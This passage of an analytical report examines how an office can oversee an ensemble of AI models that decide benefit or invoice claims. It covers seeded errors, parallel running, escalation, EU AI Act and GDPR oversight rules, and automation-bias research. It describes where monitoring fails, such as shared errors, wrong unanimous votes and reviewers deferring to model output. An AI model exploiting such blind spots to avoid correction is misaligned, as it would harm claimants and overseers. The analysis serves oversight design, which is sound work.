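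Seeded errors are mistakes that the office plants to see whether anyone catches them. Airports test their security staff this way by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose the office plants 300 errors and reviewers catch 240, or 80%. If the same reviewers find 40 genuine errors, there were probably about 50 in total. At half an hour to prepare each claim and half an hour to review it, the test takes 300 hours. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, and the office can reduce this risk by reusing the stored mistakes. The office also has to withdraw the planted claims before they trigger a payment or enter a live record.

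In parallel running, staff and the ensemble decide the same claims separately, and only the staff's decisions take effect. Three months of this covers 25,000 claims and takes 12,500 staff hours, although staff would have spent those hours anyway if the ensemble had not yet replaced them. The extra work is settling disagreements. If staff get 3% of claims wrong and the ensemble gets 0.5% wrong, there will be about 875 disagreements. A senior colleague who doesn't know which decision came from the ensemble could settle them in about 875 hours, at an hour each. Parallel running can't reveal errors that staff and the ensemble both make, and three months may not include the annual change in benefit rates.

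Escalation means passing doubtful cases to a person before the decision takes effect. When the model is right 99% of the time, the first three votes disagree on about 3% of decisions, or 29,700 a year. Because each claim contains ten decisions, 26% of claims have at least one disagreement. Reviewing those claims in full would take staff 13,000 hours a year. Reviewing only the disputed decisions, with ten minutes for each to read the relevant part of the file, would take 4,950 hours. This saves time only if the disputed decision can be understood without the rest of the claim, which is the first condition again.

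| Method | Staff hours in the example | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 3,000 claims | 1,500 a year | Errors in rare classes, and errors that auditors share |
| Targeted audit of 20 classes | 3,000 a year | Errors in classes that nobody listed |
| 300 seeded errors | 300 a year | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Parallel running for three months | 12,500, plus 875 to settle disagreements | Errors that staff and models both make |
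| Escalating disputed decisions | 4,950 a year | Errors on which the votes agree |

Without parallel running, the total is 9,750 hours a year, about a fifth of the 50,000 that staff would need to decide every claim by hand. The office would still save a lot of work, though the total leaves out appeals and system maintenance. Managers who see few errors may be tempted to move the auditors to other work.

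Escalated cases tend to be hard for the checker too. In Shu's test, the panel was about 20 percentage points less accurate on programs with a four-to-three vote than on all programs, and the software tests used as a check were about six points less accurate. Shu also simulated checks with the same overall accuracy but with errors unrelated to the program's difficulty. These improved the panel's accuracy on close votes by 14.6 points on average, compared with 11.2 for the real check. An office that assumes its staff are right on 97% of escalated claims, because they are right on 97% of all claims, will probably overestimate how much escalation helps.

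The choice of what to escalate can also go wrong. Rhodes sampled a model's reading of each record five times, hoping that the readings would vary more on conditions that needed judgement. They were no less consistent on these than on conditions that a program could settle, so repeated sampling would not have revealed which ones to escalate. More detailed instructions helped less than they appeared to. They led four models to agree on 71 conditions from financial and AI regulations that the models had previously disputed, but the new unanimous answer was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% when the models had agreed without the extra instructions.

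An office also cannot rely on one model to be cautious everywhere. In the same study, GPT-4o wrongly classed 1% of the judgement conditions in regulations as checkable by a program, the lowest share of any model. Yet on the credit agent's rules it was the least cautious of the original four. Disagreement between votes should therefore be a reason to escalate in addition to the conditions that staff have reserved for a person in advance.

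### Invoices and disability benefits

The conditions are much easier to meet when a company pays a supplier than when an agency assesses a claim for disability benefits. Before paying, the company normally checks that the invoice matches an order and that the goods arrived, while the agency has to decide how far an illness or injury limits what somebody can do.

| Condition | Matching invoices to orders | Deciding disability benefits |
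|---|---|---|
| Splits into steps | Mostly: the order, delivery note and invoice contain nearly everything | Often not: two illnesses and a medicine may matter only in combination |
| Right answer is likeliest in every class | The company can test each supplier and invoice layout | Some illnesses are too rare to test, and assessors may disagree about the answer |
| Low co-failure rate | Finance staff can establish what the company owed and count the failures | The agency can't count failures where experts disagree |
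| Known false-acceptance rate | A program compares prices, quantities and order numbers exactly | A person or a model has to judge the evidence |
| Correct shared records | Another department writes the orders, so the models need no power to change them | A faulty summary of a medical report can stay in the file and affect later reviews |
| Errors reversed before harm | The company can hold payment until the due date or recover it from the next invoice | The claimant may go without income until an appeal succeeds |
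| Someone answerable | The head of finance, who can stop payments | The head of the agency, who also has legal duties to claimants |

For invoices, a language model mainly has to read documents that arrive in different layouts. An ordinary program can then do the matching and pass whatever doesn't match to a person. If an audit takes five minutes per invoice, auditing 3,000 takes 250 hours. If the audit finds no errors, it shows that fewer than one in 1,000 invoices are wrong. The company can also set its tolerance for errors in money, and stop auditing small invoices when the audit costs more than it recovers.

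Matching can still fail in ways nobody specified. A supplier might send the same invoice twice, and each copy would match the order. A criminal might copy a real invoice and change only the bank account. The company needs separate checks for duplicates and for changed bank accounts, and it has to keep looking for tricks that didn't appear in last year's invoices.

An audit of disability decisions is slower and less conclusive. If a proper reassessment takes four hours, 3,000 of them take 12,000 hours. If two competent assessors also disagree on one claim in ten, comparing the ensemble with either of them can't establish an error rate of one in 1,000, because most differences would reflect the assessors' own disagreement. The agency could have expert panels settle the disputed claims, but this multiplies the hours, and some claims may have no single right answer.

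An ensemble could still do parts of the work, such as translating letters, finding missing forms and checking that dates agree. The agency might also let it grant the clearest claims and send every proposed refusal to a person. Wrongful grants would cost public money, but no claimant would lose an income through a model's mistake alone, as long as the person reconsiders each refusal instead of just approving it.

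### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list of these systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list almost certainly covers systems that handle disability benefits, but it does not cover systems that match suppliers' invoices.

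A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. It also classes as high-risk a system that only flags applications for a fraud check, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Translating applications is exempt, and so is summarising medical reports if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A system that assesses only companies' claims for reimbursement falls outside this high-risk category. If an ensemble splits a claim into steps, some steps would probably be exempt on their own, but the whole process is unlikely to be exempt if it ends in a recommendation on the claim.

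The duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended text on EUR-Lex exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that starts using a system before December 2027 could therefore have more than two further years to comply, unless it significantly changes the design first.

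The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's requirements for human oversight. The provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it goes wrong, override any decision and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the version before the July 2026 amendments, covers the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them, and suspend its use if it finds that the system may present a serious enough risk.

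To interpret an ensemble's output, a reviewer would have to know what its votes mean. Even a unanimous vote isn't conclusive, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong. The reviewer would need to see the documents as well as the votes, and have the power to reverse a unanimous decision. The two articles don't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer has to catch, so an organisation could appoint qualified reviewers and still give them too many files.

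Article 14 requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify the identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces adds that both people may work for the same organisation, and that one may be the person operating the system. Agreement between two models would not satisfy the rule. The rule does not apply to decisions about benefits, where one reviewer is enough.

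Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. National or EU law can also authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards, and a benefits agency would most likely have to rely on such a law.

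A decision can still count as automated if a person merely signs it off. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an ensemble's recommendation might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

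The Commission has proposed making Article 22 more permissive than the existing text, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, calls a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft by the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped that change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

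### How well people review automated advice

Both laws rely on people noticing when a system is wrong, and experiments suggest they often don't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but occasionally failed to report an event. These students responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

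Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

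A better system may make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. These figures may not carry over to reading claims, but a caseworker who has found nothing wrong in 200 files has less reason to read the next one closely. Seeded errors could also help here by giving reviewers something to find.

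The law's two remedies, awareness and a second person, did only moderately well in a later flight experiment. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the aid failed to alert them. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

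These results don't show that people trust machines more than each other. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants, including more than a thousand civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. Caseworkers might therefore defer to a senior colleague's draft in much the same way. But deference to an ensemble would affect far more decisions, because an ensemble can draft thousands a day while a colleague drafts a few.

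The most direct way to keep the ensemble's answer from influencing reviewers is to have them decide the case before they see it. This takes as long as deciding the case without the ensemble, so an office can do this only for a sample of cases and for the decisions where an error would do most harm. Elsewhere, it can measure the influence by giving two groups of reviewers the same seeded errors and showing only one group the ensemble's answer. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 errors unaided but only 40 when they see the answer first, showing it to them triples the number they miss, from 20 to 60.
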